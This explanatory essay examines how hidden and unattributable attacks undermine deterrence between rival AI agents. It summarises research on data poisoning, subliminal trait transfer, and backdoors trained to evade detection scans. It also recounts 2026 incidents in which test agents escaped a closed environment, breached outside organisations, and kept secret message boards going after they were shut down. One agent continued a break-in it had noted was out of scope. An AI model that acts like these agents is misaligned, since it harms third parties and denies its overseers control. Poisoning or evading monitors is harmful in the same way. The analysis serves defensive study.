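# How undetectable and unattributable attacks weaken deterrence between rival AI agents

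## What does deterrence need, and what do hidden attacks remove?

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing a potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Much of the theory was developed for nuclear weapons, where a victim would know within minutes that a bomb had exploded and could usually tell who had sent it. Governments and scholars later tried to apply the theory to attacks on computer networks, where victims often don't know that they have been attacked or who did it. The same difficulty would arise between rival AI agents, which are AI systems that have conflicting goals and can harm one another, with or without people directing them. One agent could use covert subversion against another, which means secretly changing how the other system behaves or performs.

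Suppose two companies each let an AI system run most of their research. One system plants altered documents on websites from which the other company collects training data. Three months later, that company finishes training a new model and finds that it is bad at the one task the company needed it for. Training can also fail because of faulty chips, coding errors and poor data that nobody tampered with, and the company's engineers find some of each when they look for a cause. They cannot tell whether the model was sabotaged, so the company does not retaliate against anyone. The system that planted the documents could have predicted this before it started.

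### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards, while deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed or not worth the resources it would take. The company in the example could use punishment by announcing that it will retaliate against anyone who tampers with its models, and denial by screening its training data and keeping clean copies of earlier models to fall back on. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, counts quick recovery as a form of denial, since an attacker that sees that the damage didn't last has less reason to try again. It also points out that denial works regardless of who is attacking. For example, a filter stops a poisoned document even if nobody learns who wrote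 it.

Punishment asks for more:

- The victim has to notice the attack.
- It has to identify the attacker.
- The threatened reply has to be credible, so that the attacker believes the victim can carry it out and will.
- The attacker has to know all this beforehand, because a penalty that comes as a surprise has deterred nobody.

Uribe and colleagues list their own conditions for deterrence, taken from rational actor theory. The defender must communicate the threat, and the adversary must find it credible, believe the defender can carry it out, and weigh costs against benefits. The list does not include detection, which is noticing that an attack has happened, or attribution, which is working out who made it. The study discusses these later, as two separate problems of cyberspace. Attribution usually gives a probability rather than a certainty.

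Deterrence has to work before an attack, so it depends on the attacker's own estimate of its chances of being caught, whatever the true chances are. Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, observes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that an attacker knows what it did but cannot be sure how good its victim's investigators are. If a company keeps its excellent monitoring secret, it may catch attackers without having deterred any of them. A reputation for catching attackers, on the other hand, might keep them away for years even if the company's monitoring is poor.

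### The expected penalty

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, start from a point that earlier writers had already made: to find the penalty an attacker should expect, multiply the threatened penalty by the probability that the victim blames the right party. Adding the chance that the victim notices at all, and the chance that it goes through with its reply, gives the basic condition. An attack pays when

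gain > (chance of detection) × (chance of correct attribution) × (chance of reply) × (penalty).

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so the probability of correct attribution is the probability that the victim names the right attacker once it has noticed the attack.

Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 10 and the victim threatens a penalty of 100. If detection, attribution and reply are all certain, the attacker expects to lose 100 to gain 10, so it doesn't attack. Now suppose the chance of detection is 0.3, the chance of correct attribution is 0.5 and the chance of reply is 0.5. The chance of all three is 0.075, so the expected penalty is only 7.5, less than the gain from attacking. To restore deterrence at those odds, the victim would have to threaten a penalty of more than 133. The figures are invented, but they show how moderate doubts about each step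 can together reduce the expected penalty by more than nine tenths.

| Chance of detection | Chance of correct attribution | Chance of reply | Expected penalty, if the threat is 100 | Penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | more than 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | more than 67 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | more than 133 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | more than 800 |
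| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no penalty is enough |

Threatening a heavier penalty may not make up for a low chance of getting caught. Martin Libicki, one of the first scholars to write at length about deterrence in cyberspace, accepts that the penalty has to rise as the odds of getting caught fall. But Uribe and colleagues report that he warns against relying on this, because a heavier penalty is more likely to look out of proportion to the offence, and the attacker then doubts that the victim would ever impose it. Raising the penalty can therefore lower another term in the condition, the attacker's estimate of the chance of reply. If the victim in the example raises its threat from 100 to 134, and that estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as a result, the expected penalty is about 8, and the attack is still worthwhile.

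Uribe and colleagues add evidence from criminal justice, where making punishment more certain has improved deterrence but making it more severe has not. That finding is about people and may not hold for AI systems. The condition for deterrence carries over more easily, because it applies to anything that weighs expected losses against expected gains, though it is less clear whether a given AI agent does so. States don't fit the theory perfectly either, because, as Uribe and colleagues note, they are bureaucracies full of people with competing aims. An AI system that pursues a measurable objective might be closer than any state to the calculating attacker the theory assumes. But it might also be indifferent to the losses that states fear, in which case the victim would first have to find out what counts as a penalty for it.

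### Three kinds of error

Baliga and colleagues sort a victim's possible mistakes into three kinds. In a detection failure, the victim does not notice an attack. In a misidentification, the victim notices an attack but blames the wrong party. In a false alarm, the victim believes that someone attacked it when no one did. States and political parties have made all three mistakes.

Stuxnet, the best-known detection failure, was a computer worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints a June 2012 New York Times account in which participants described a joint American and Israeli operation. The worm spent weeks recording the plant's normal operations. It then made the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, speed up or slow down until they broke,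 while sending the control room signals that all was well. No two attacks were exactly alike. When the machines began to fail in 2008, the Iranians were mystified, and one of the planners said the attacks were meant to make them blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

The centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway, which helped hide the attack. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, more than the usual rate of breakage would explain. The newspaper's sources put the loss of nearly 1,000 machines later, in the summer of 2010, so the dating is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a December 2010 analysis from the Institute for Science and International Security, concludes that the worm failed if its purpose was to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a time if its purpose was to break a limited number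 and stay hard to detect. As with the failed training run, the operator sees the damage but misses the attack because ordinary failures give the attacker cover.

Misidentification nearly had graver consequences in February 1998, when the United States was preparing for war with Iraq and intruders broke into at least 11 Department of Defense systems. Investigators named the episode Solar Sunrise. According to the National Security Archive (2023), officials suspected Iraq because the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections, and because the intruders had come through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. After three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who guided them. Both Californians confessed, according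 to an FBI memo in the Archive. Baliga and colleagues write that the government initially attributed the intrusions to Iraq and went as far as sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The declassified papers show strong suspicion of Iraq but no formal accusation.

As far as the documents show, nobody had framed Iraq. The timing and route of the attack were enough to cast suspicion on it. An attacker can also cause the same mistake deliberately with a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2016 theft of files from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. A supposed lone Romanian hacker claimed responsibility, but American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him.

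That theft was still recent in August 2018, when two technology companies told the committee about a website imitating the login page of its voter database. Party officials took it for preparation to steal passwords and contacted federal law enforcement (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, Associated Press). The alarm lasted about two days. The site belonged to a contractor whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to test security without telling the national office. The committee's first announcement had looked like a warning of more foreign interference, according to MPR News' *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (2018). Baliga and colleagues describe the incident as an apparent Russian attack, and Russia was the natural suspect, though Barrow does not report that the party formally accused anyone.

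False alarms weaken deterrence because a rival compares attacking with holding back, and false alarms make holding back less safe. In the earlier example, attacking carried an expected penalty of 7.5. If the victim is so quick to accuse that a rival which does nothing still has a 3 per cent chance of suffering the penalty of 100, holding back carries an expected loss of 3, so attacking adds only 4.5. A company that misses one act of sabotage and then treats every failed training run as an attack would catch more saboteurs, but it would also accuse more innocent rivals, who would then have less to lose by attacking.

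### Nothing to answer, or no one to answer

In the basic condition, the expected penalty falls to zero if the probability of either detection or attribution is zero, so the two are interchangeable to the attacker. They leave the victim in very different positions. If the victim can't detect an attack, it has no reason to investigate, so it goes on using the subverted system and perhaps builds the next one on top of it. A victim that detects an attack but can't attribute it doesn't know whom to punish, but it can still repair the damage, restore a clean copy, tighten its defences and warn others. It can even retaliate based on a guess, despite the risks.

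A victim can only begin searching for the culprit after detecting the attack, so skilled investigators are no use until then. Once the victim knows about the attack but not who carried it out, better monitoring does little to help. The attack on Natanz was uncovered in stages. An error in the code let the worm escape the plant, and outside researchers found it in 2010. Specialists who analyzed it learned how it worked but, according to D'Ascanio, reached no conclusion about who was responsible. An Iranian official blamed "Westerners" in November 2010, and the detailed American account followed in 2012. Nye reports that some analysts regard the attacks on American financial institutions in 2012 and 2013 as Iran's retaliation. If they are right, Iran responded about four years after the first centrifuges failed. Uribe and colleagues presume that such delays weaken deterrence, but add that no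 one knows by how much.

Attributing an attack involves several questions. An investigator might identify the machine used, its owner, its operator or its location without establishing who is responsible or whether that party intended the harm. Attribution is harder still with AI agents, because an investigator who traces poisoned data to a particular AI system still has to ask whether its operator ordered the attack, the system chose it unprompted, or a third party had already subverted the system.

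### Where the worry came from

Within about a year of Solar Sunrise, the head of the FBI-based centre that protected US critical infrastructure described the problem to a Senate subcommittee. In *Statement for the Record*, Michael Vatis (1999) said that an intruder's identity, location and aim are usually unclear at first. The same intrusion could be vandalism, organised crime, espionage or the start of a military attack, he said, and the president could not decide on a military response until someone had established the facts.

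William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile comes with a "return address" and a computer virus generally does not. Finding the attacker, he wrote, might take months, if it was possible at all. He concluded that deterrence would have to rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation. Libicki, though his subject was punishment, also thought that defence should have the larger role. In 2011 Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, warned Congress that it was "a recipe for failure" to casually apply ideas from physical conflict, where everyone assumes attribution, to cyberspace, where attribution is frequently the problem.

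Nye was less pessimistic. He thought the comparison with nuclear weapons had misled people, because nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack, while much of what happens in cyberspace resembles crime, which states deter only in part. He called attribution a formidable problem but treated it as a matter of degree, and argued that defenders can often attribute attacks well enough for threats of punishment to deter some of them. Baliga and colleagues answered Hayden with a formal model of a defender who must guess which of several suspects attacked it.

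## Can an AI system be attacked without the victim knowing it or knowing who did it?

How likely an attacker is to get caught is partly an empirical question, and some evidence about AI systems is now available. Since 2025, researchers have subverted language models to test how little it takes and how hard the damage is to detect. In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking tests in closed environments broke into the computers of outside organisations. Records of those break-ins show how long people took to notice the agents and trace where they came from.

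### How much poison an attacker needs

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data at either stage so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. This might be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. Backdoors suit covert attackers because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

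In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues had assumed 0.1 per cent in a 2024 experiment. If that were the rule, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training text is more than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that change as a model learns), and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

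The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, regardless of model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text, about 1/600 of the share in the earlier experiment. The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuned models with backdoors scored about as well on standard benchmarks as those without, so a developer who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

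If the number of documents needed stays about the same even for the biggest models, larger datasets help the attacker by offering more places to plant them. But Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning a company does before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In their own tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. It is also easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. A rival would more likely want the model to make subtle errors in one kind of research, and nobody knows how many documents that would take.

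### Poison that looks like ordinary data

A company that screens its data might throw out a document that ends in gibberish, and screening does work against conspicuous poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried two filters on a known attack that inserts a strange word into the training examples. One filter compared word frequencies with those in normal data, and the other was a language model that looked for anything suspicious. Each filter caught every poisoned example. Poisoned data is harder to catch when it contains nothing odd.

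Cloud and colleagues described the best-known example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on the data picks up the trait. In their demonstration, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers in which a person checking them would have found no reference to owls. A student trained on those numbers then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

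In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more dangerous than a fondness for owls can pass between models in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, and then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The sequences contained no names or French, but the student still answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and on none of those with a man's name, so part of the backdoor had passed through the numbers. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model.

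Both results need qualifying when applied to rivals. In the chess experiment and one version of the French experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word as well as from the numbers it wrote. An attacker who plants text on a website can't deliver those probabilities. The other version used only the numbers, but it took 4.5 million sequences, compared with 90,000 for the first. The teacher and student also came from the same base model, as in most of this research, whereas rival developers usually build their own.

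Researchers have disputed all year whether subliminal learning works between different models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in June that it is a side effect of LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect grew and then shrank as they made the add-on larger, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. A student model that learned to favour wolves named them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them, not much above the 8.9 per cent before training. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

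By October there was evidence against the strong form of that claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training a whole model, though a very small one of 160 million parameters. They also found a much weaker effect between models that differed in their starting values, training data, size and design. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting values and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student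 trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent.

Hidden signals in numbers seem to pass between rivals' different models, but too weakly to be much use as a weapon. Signals in ordinary prose transfer better. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, a model with a concealed preference, such as for the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, wrote short answers to everyday questions. The answers looked harmless, but other developers' models picked up the preference from them; text from Google's Gemma, for example, changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

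The team then tested 11 data-level defences against its own attack, some of them stronger than any real defender could mount. In one, the team gave a language model a full description of the attack, including what the poison was promoting, and had it remove suspicious examples. It flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about as often as filters flagged clean data. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 80 per cent when the team deleted a tenth of the data at random. Having another model rewrite every answer in the data only lowered this to 60 per cent.

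This poison's strength depended on its share of the data, which was not true of Souly and colleagues' documents. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Every example was poisoned in the main experiments, and half were in the backdoor experiments. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of the victim's fine-tuning data, perhaps as a contractor, and a few hundred web pages would not be enough. Souly and colleagues needed very few documents, but theirs looked strange, while this poison looked innocent but required a lot of text. Neither experiment shows an attack that is both small and innocent-looking, which a covert attacker without access to the victim's suppliers would need.

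### Searching the finished model

A company that misses the poison can still examine the trained model. Asking the model direct questions sometimes works. When Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models about their likes and loyalties, a judging model flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged 30 per cent of a clean model's answers. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

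The largest effort to do better was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful. Neither method solved the problem for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The report also describes complete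 removal as unsolved, so a company that finds a backdoor can't be sure it is gone unless it goes back to an earlier model or trains a new one.

Later results are more encouraging. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 language models with fixed-output backdoors, without knowing the trigger or output beforehand, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was more varied, such as writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. The largest model in the trial had 14 billion parameters.

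Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The false alarm rate matters because most models presumably have no backdoor. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, 10 of them with backdoors, and the scanner detects backdoors at the same rate as in the trial and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. It will raise about 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The company would then have good reason to examine each flagged model more closely, but an alarm alone would be very weak grounds for accusing anyone.

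These tests also used backdoors that had not been adapted to evade the scanner, whereas a real attacker can study the scanner and adapt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a scan of the parameters alone on two small models. The scan recovered part of the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of 16 when the attacker knew how the scan worked and trained the model to avoid it. Some of those 16 models still had traces of the trigger in their parameters, but the scan's method of combining them failed. A better scan might find them, though the attacker could then adapt again.

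A search for a backdoor can find hints of the trigger without finding the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases about deployment when the trigger was a fixed marker containing that word. In a second model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method produced role-play in old-fashioned English. None of the phrases set off the backdoor in either model, so an investigator would have had a good hint about where to look but would not yet have seen the model misbehave.

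Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing of its answers would reveal. The proof assumes that the attacker trains the model, so it is more relevant to buying finished models from strangers than to rivals who can only plant poisoned documents on websites.

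Even a confirmed backdoor does not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own. A model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it just like a planted trigger. They call these weaknesses "natural" trojans and say that they blur the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one. The planners of Stuxnet wanted Iran to mistake an attack for bad parts, but a company that has read the literature on backdoors could easily mistake a natural flaw for an attack.

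### Tracing poison to whoever planted it

Suppose the company is sure that somebody poisoned its model. To name the culprit, it would have to find the poisoned documents, trace them to their source, and connect that source to a rival.

The difficulty of finding the poisoned documents depends on the kind of poison. If the company has recovered a backdoor's fixed trigger phrase, it can search the training data for that phrase. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, this would have found all 250 documents, since each contained the trigger. Innocent-looking poison gives an investigator much less evidence. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of their own poison and tested whether it could sort examples into five groups, one clean and four with different hidden preferences. It was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

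There may be no individual documents that carry the attack. Tang and colleagues took the number sequences from one of their teacher models and replaced all the numbers with random ones drawn in the same proportions. The random sequences still passed on between 40 and 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of models, and 5 to 36 per cent in another. When the signal lies in how often things occur across thousands of examples, an investigator can't find it by inspecting or removing any single example. The investigator could still try to identify the batch of data that carried the signal by training copies of the model, each with a different batch left out. That would be expensive for a large model, and it would identify the batch but not its author.

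A company that logs where and when it collected each document, and from which supplier, can at least narrow the search for the attacker. Draganov and colleagues recommend such records as one part of a defence. They help most with data that somebody sold or wrote to order, because the company has a contract and a name. Even then, the supplier may be a victim too. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples.

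Records of training data taken from the web may show the address a text came from, but not who wrote it. Millions of people and programs write the public web, many under invented names, and a page may have changed hands or had several editors. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate as much as 6.5 per cent of the text of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. A log would show that a poisoned passage came from a particular article on a particular day, but investigators would still have to identify the person behind the account that edited it, and that person's employer. Similar detective work took three weeks in Solar Sunrise, where investigators had live intrusions to follow, whereas training data may be months old by the time anyone suspects it. The attacker also never has to enter the victim's network, because the victim's own software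 downloads the poisoned text, so the logs that would expose a break-in contain no evidence.

Subliminal learning could also cause a victim to blame the wrong attacker. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If a model with a hidden trait produces some of that text, the trait may spread to the next model without anyone intending it. Dubiński and colleagues raise this as a concern about accidents. But a poisoned model could also contain evidence pointing to a rival because somebody had subverted the rival first, or because the rival had a quirk it had never noticed.

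### Two forecasts about AI and attribution

Writers on security disagree about whether AI will make attacks in general easier or harder to attribute. Lohn (2025) sets out both sides in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Investigators have often relied on the habits of human hackers, and attacks with less human involvement leave fewer such clues. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI system to write their code, the code no longer helps to tell them apart. An attacker could also stage a false flag with little effort by instructing an AI system to work in the style of another group.

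AI could also make attackers easier to identify. Lohn points out that it can sift more evidence from more sources than human analysts can, and might reach a conclusion in time to act on it instead of months or years later. Even if no human took part in the attack, many clues would survive, including motives, the ownership of the machines used, and what leaders said to one another. If attackers have to rent their AI from a company, the company's records may show what they asked for. Lohn does not say whether AI will help attackers or investigators more, and he describes his assessments as preliminary.

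In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory consider whether nuclear-age deterrence will still work. They think AI could take away the reliable attribution that nuclear deterrence benefits from, by producing weapons whose origin is very hard to trace or by flooding an investigation with disinformation. They don't estimate how likely this is.

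Neither work had a real attack by autonomous AI agents to go on. By the summer of 2026 there were several.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safety guardrails and put them in a closed environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software. Without instructions from any human, the agents got out through that link and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* summarises an inquiry that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, carried out with help from Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI got in touch.

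OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack within days, but the likely source became clear only when OpenAI examined its own systems.

OpenAI caught its agents misbehaving about a week before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not connect them with the attack until 20 July. SC Media (2026) reported that two OpenAI staff, speaking at the Black Hat security conference, traced the episode back to early May, when agents that were stuck on their tests began leaving each other messages in a shared file store. By late May some agents had reached the internet. Between 4 and 6 July they took over an internal software server. OpenAI fixed the flaw and cut off the message board, but the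 agents set up another. At the time of the talk, the company was using AI to search more than 7 billion log entries for anything else the agents had done.

*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes two cases in which outsiders found activity by OpenAI's AI. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts on about 13 May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report did mention the theft of one user's credential, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond that. They found no sign that it had led to a breach. In the other case, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible for malicious activity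 on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

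| Target | When it happened | Who noticed | Who identified the source | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Anthropic, by 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Hugging Face, user accounts and probing | 13 May | An outside researcher, in September | The same researcher, with two outside experts agreeing | About 4 months |
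| Hugging Face, main breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| RubyGems | 2026 | The Nightingale Collective | The Nightingale Collective, before OpenAI's own staff | Dates not public |

The Australian government went almost as long without knowing about an incident at its Medicare portal. It happened on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

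In one encouraging case for defenders, Hugging Face noticed a fast attack by many agents at once and stopped it without outside help. Its team also used AI to investigate, as Lohn expected defenders to do, and worked through more than 17,000 logged events. The leading American models refused to help because their guardrails could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the team ran a Chinese model on its own machines.

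The agents were also recognisable. The Cloud Security Alliance lists habits that identified them as AI: they repeated steps that had already succeeded, followed brilliant moves with pointless commands, tried many things in parallel, and left encryption keys behind. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said that the behaviour in the May probing matched that of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". These agents had many of the quirks that investigators look for, which Lohn worried that attacks by AI would lack.

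Recognising an agent by its habits may not help much against a rival. Hegel could make the comparison with the May probing only because the July attack had already revealed the agents' behaviour. A victim would have no such record for the first attack by an unfamiliar agent. Help Net Security notes that these habits may fade as models improve. Recognising the agent also doesn't necessarily identify the attacker. The agents in this case were easy to trace to their developer because they were running in its own tests. If thousands of customers had been using the same model, its habits wouldn't have shown which of them was responsible, and an attacker could have tried to frame a rival by renting the model the rival was known to use.

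The agents also made little effort to hide. As far as anyone can tell, they were after test answers, though the solutions they took belonged to a different test. Their choice of target was a clue to who was responsible, because few human thieves would break into a company for the answers to an AI exam. A rival agent seeking a lasting advantage would have reason to move slowly, clean up after itself and take nothing. The July attack is a poor guide to how often a defender would catch that kind of intruder, and the quieter May probing is probably a better one. The probing went unidentified for about four months, even though the operator had no reason to conceal it and was searching its own records for the last part of that time.

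The table also lists only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate, and adding more detail about those attacks wouldn't change that. The May probing and the RubyGems incident might not be in it if outsiders had not looked. The cases establish only that detection can take months even when an attacker is careless, and that more incidents kept coming to light after the companies had begun to look.

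### When the operator does not know

In the older cases, someone on the attacking side always knew the truth. Stuxnet's planners knew what was happening at Natanz, and the teenagers in California knew that Iraq had nothing to do with their intrusions. But for weeks in 2026, no human, including the people running OpenAI's agents, knew that the agents were responsible for some of that year's intrusions.

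That undermines leaders' communications as evidence, which Lohn lists among the clues that would remain if an AI system carried out a whole attack. An intelligence service reading OpenAI's internal messages in June would have found no order to attack Hugging Face or discussion of one, and could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was innocent. Asking the company would not have helped either, because it could have honestly but wrongly denied the attack.

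OpenAI, which operated the agents, had the best evidence: logs of their activity and their written reasoning. One agent noted that breaking into an outside system was beyond the scope of its task, but continued because other agents were doing it. Hugging Face could see only what reached its own machines. The two companies cooperated, and OpenAI had reasons to be open, but a hostile rival that found the same evidence in its logs could delete it.

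Lohn notes that attackers in cyberspace already count on being able to claim innocence. A developer that ordered an attack can now say that its agents escaped from a test, which is believable because agents have done so several times. To disprove this, the victim would need to know what instructions the agents received, and that information is inside the rival's systems.

Deterrence depends on an attacker weighing a gain against a penalty, so it also fits the accidental cases badly. OpenAI did not weigh the two before its agents attacked Hugging Face, because it did not know there was a decision to make. A threat of punishment could have made it guard its test environment more closely. It is unclear whether any threat could have affected the agents themselves, since they were pursuing the answers to a test and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they considered a penalty for OpenAI.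 The law has not settled who should pay for such an accident. Hugging Face and OpenAI resolved their dispute privately, with Hugging Face joining a programme that gives selected defenders access to OpenAI's models, so no court had to decide whether an operator is to blame for an attack it neither ordered nor noticed.

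## What happens to threats of retaliation when the culprit must be guessed?

A victim that can't prove who attacked it still has to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom. The basic condition for deterrence treats the chance of correct attribution as fixed. Baliga and colleagues instead derive it from the evidence and how often each suspect attacks. Each suspect, in turn, takes into account how likely the victim is to blame somebody else.

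### The model

The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. Baliga and colleagues had states in mind, but the defender could equally be an AI developer and the attackers rival agents. A round has three steps:

1. At most one rival gets an opportunity to attack. It knows how much it would gain and decides whether to go ahead.
2. The developer receives a signal, which means all the evidence it has, such as which systems failed, which servers were involved and the style of any malicious code. The same signal can follow an attack by A, an attack by B or no attack at all, with different probabilities. One possible signal is that nothing seems wrong.
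3. The developer estimates how likely each rival is to be guilty, and retaliates against one, several or none of them.

Retaliating against the guilty rival makes up for part of the damage, perhaps by interrupting the attack or by building a reputation for hitting back, but never for all of it, so the developer always prefers peace. Retaliating against an innocent rival leaves the developer worse off than doing nothing. In the model, a rival's loss from retaliation is 1, and its gain from attacking is measured on the same scale.

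A rival attacks if its gain is greater than a cutoff, x*:

x* = Σ (π_i − π_0) × r_i

For each signal, π_i is the probability of that signal if rival i attacks, π_0 is its probability if nobody attacks, and r_i is the probability that the developer retaliates against i after seeing it. Σ adds up these products over all the signals.

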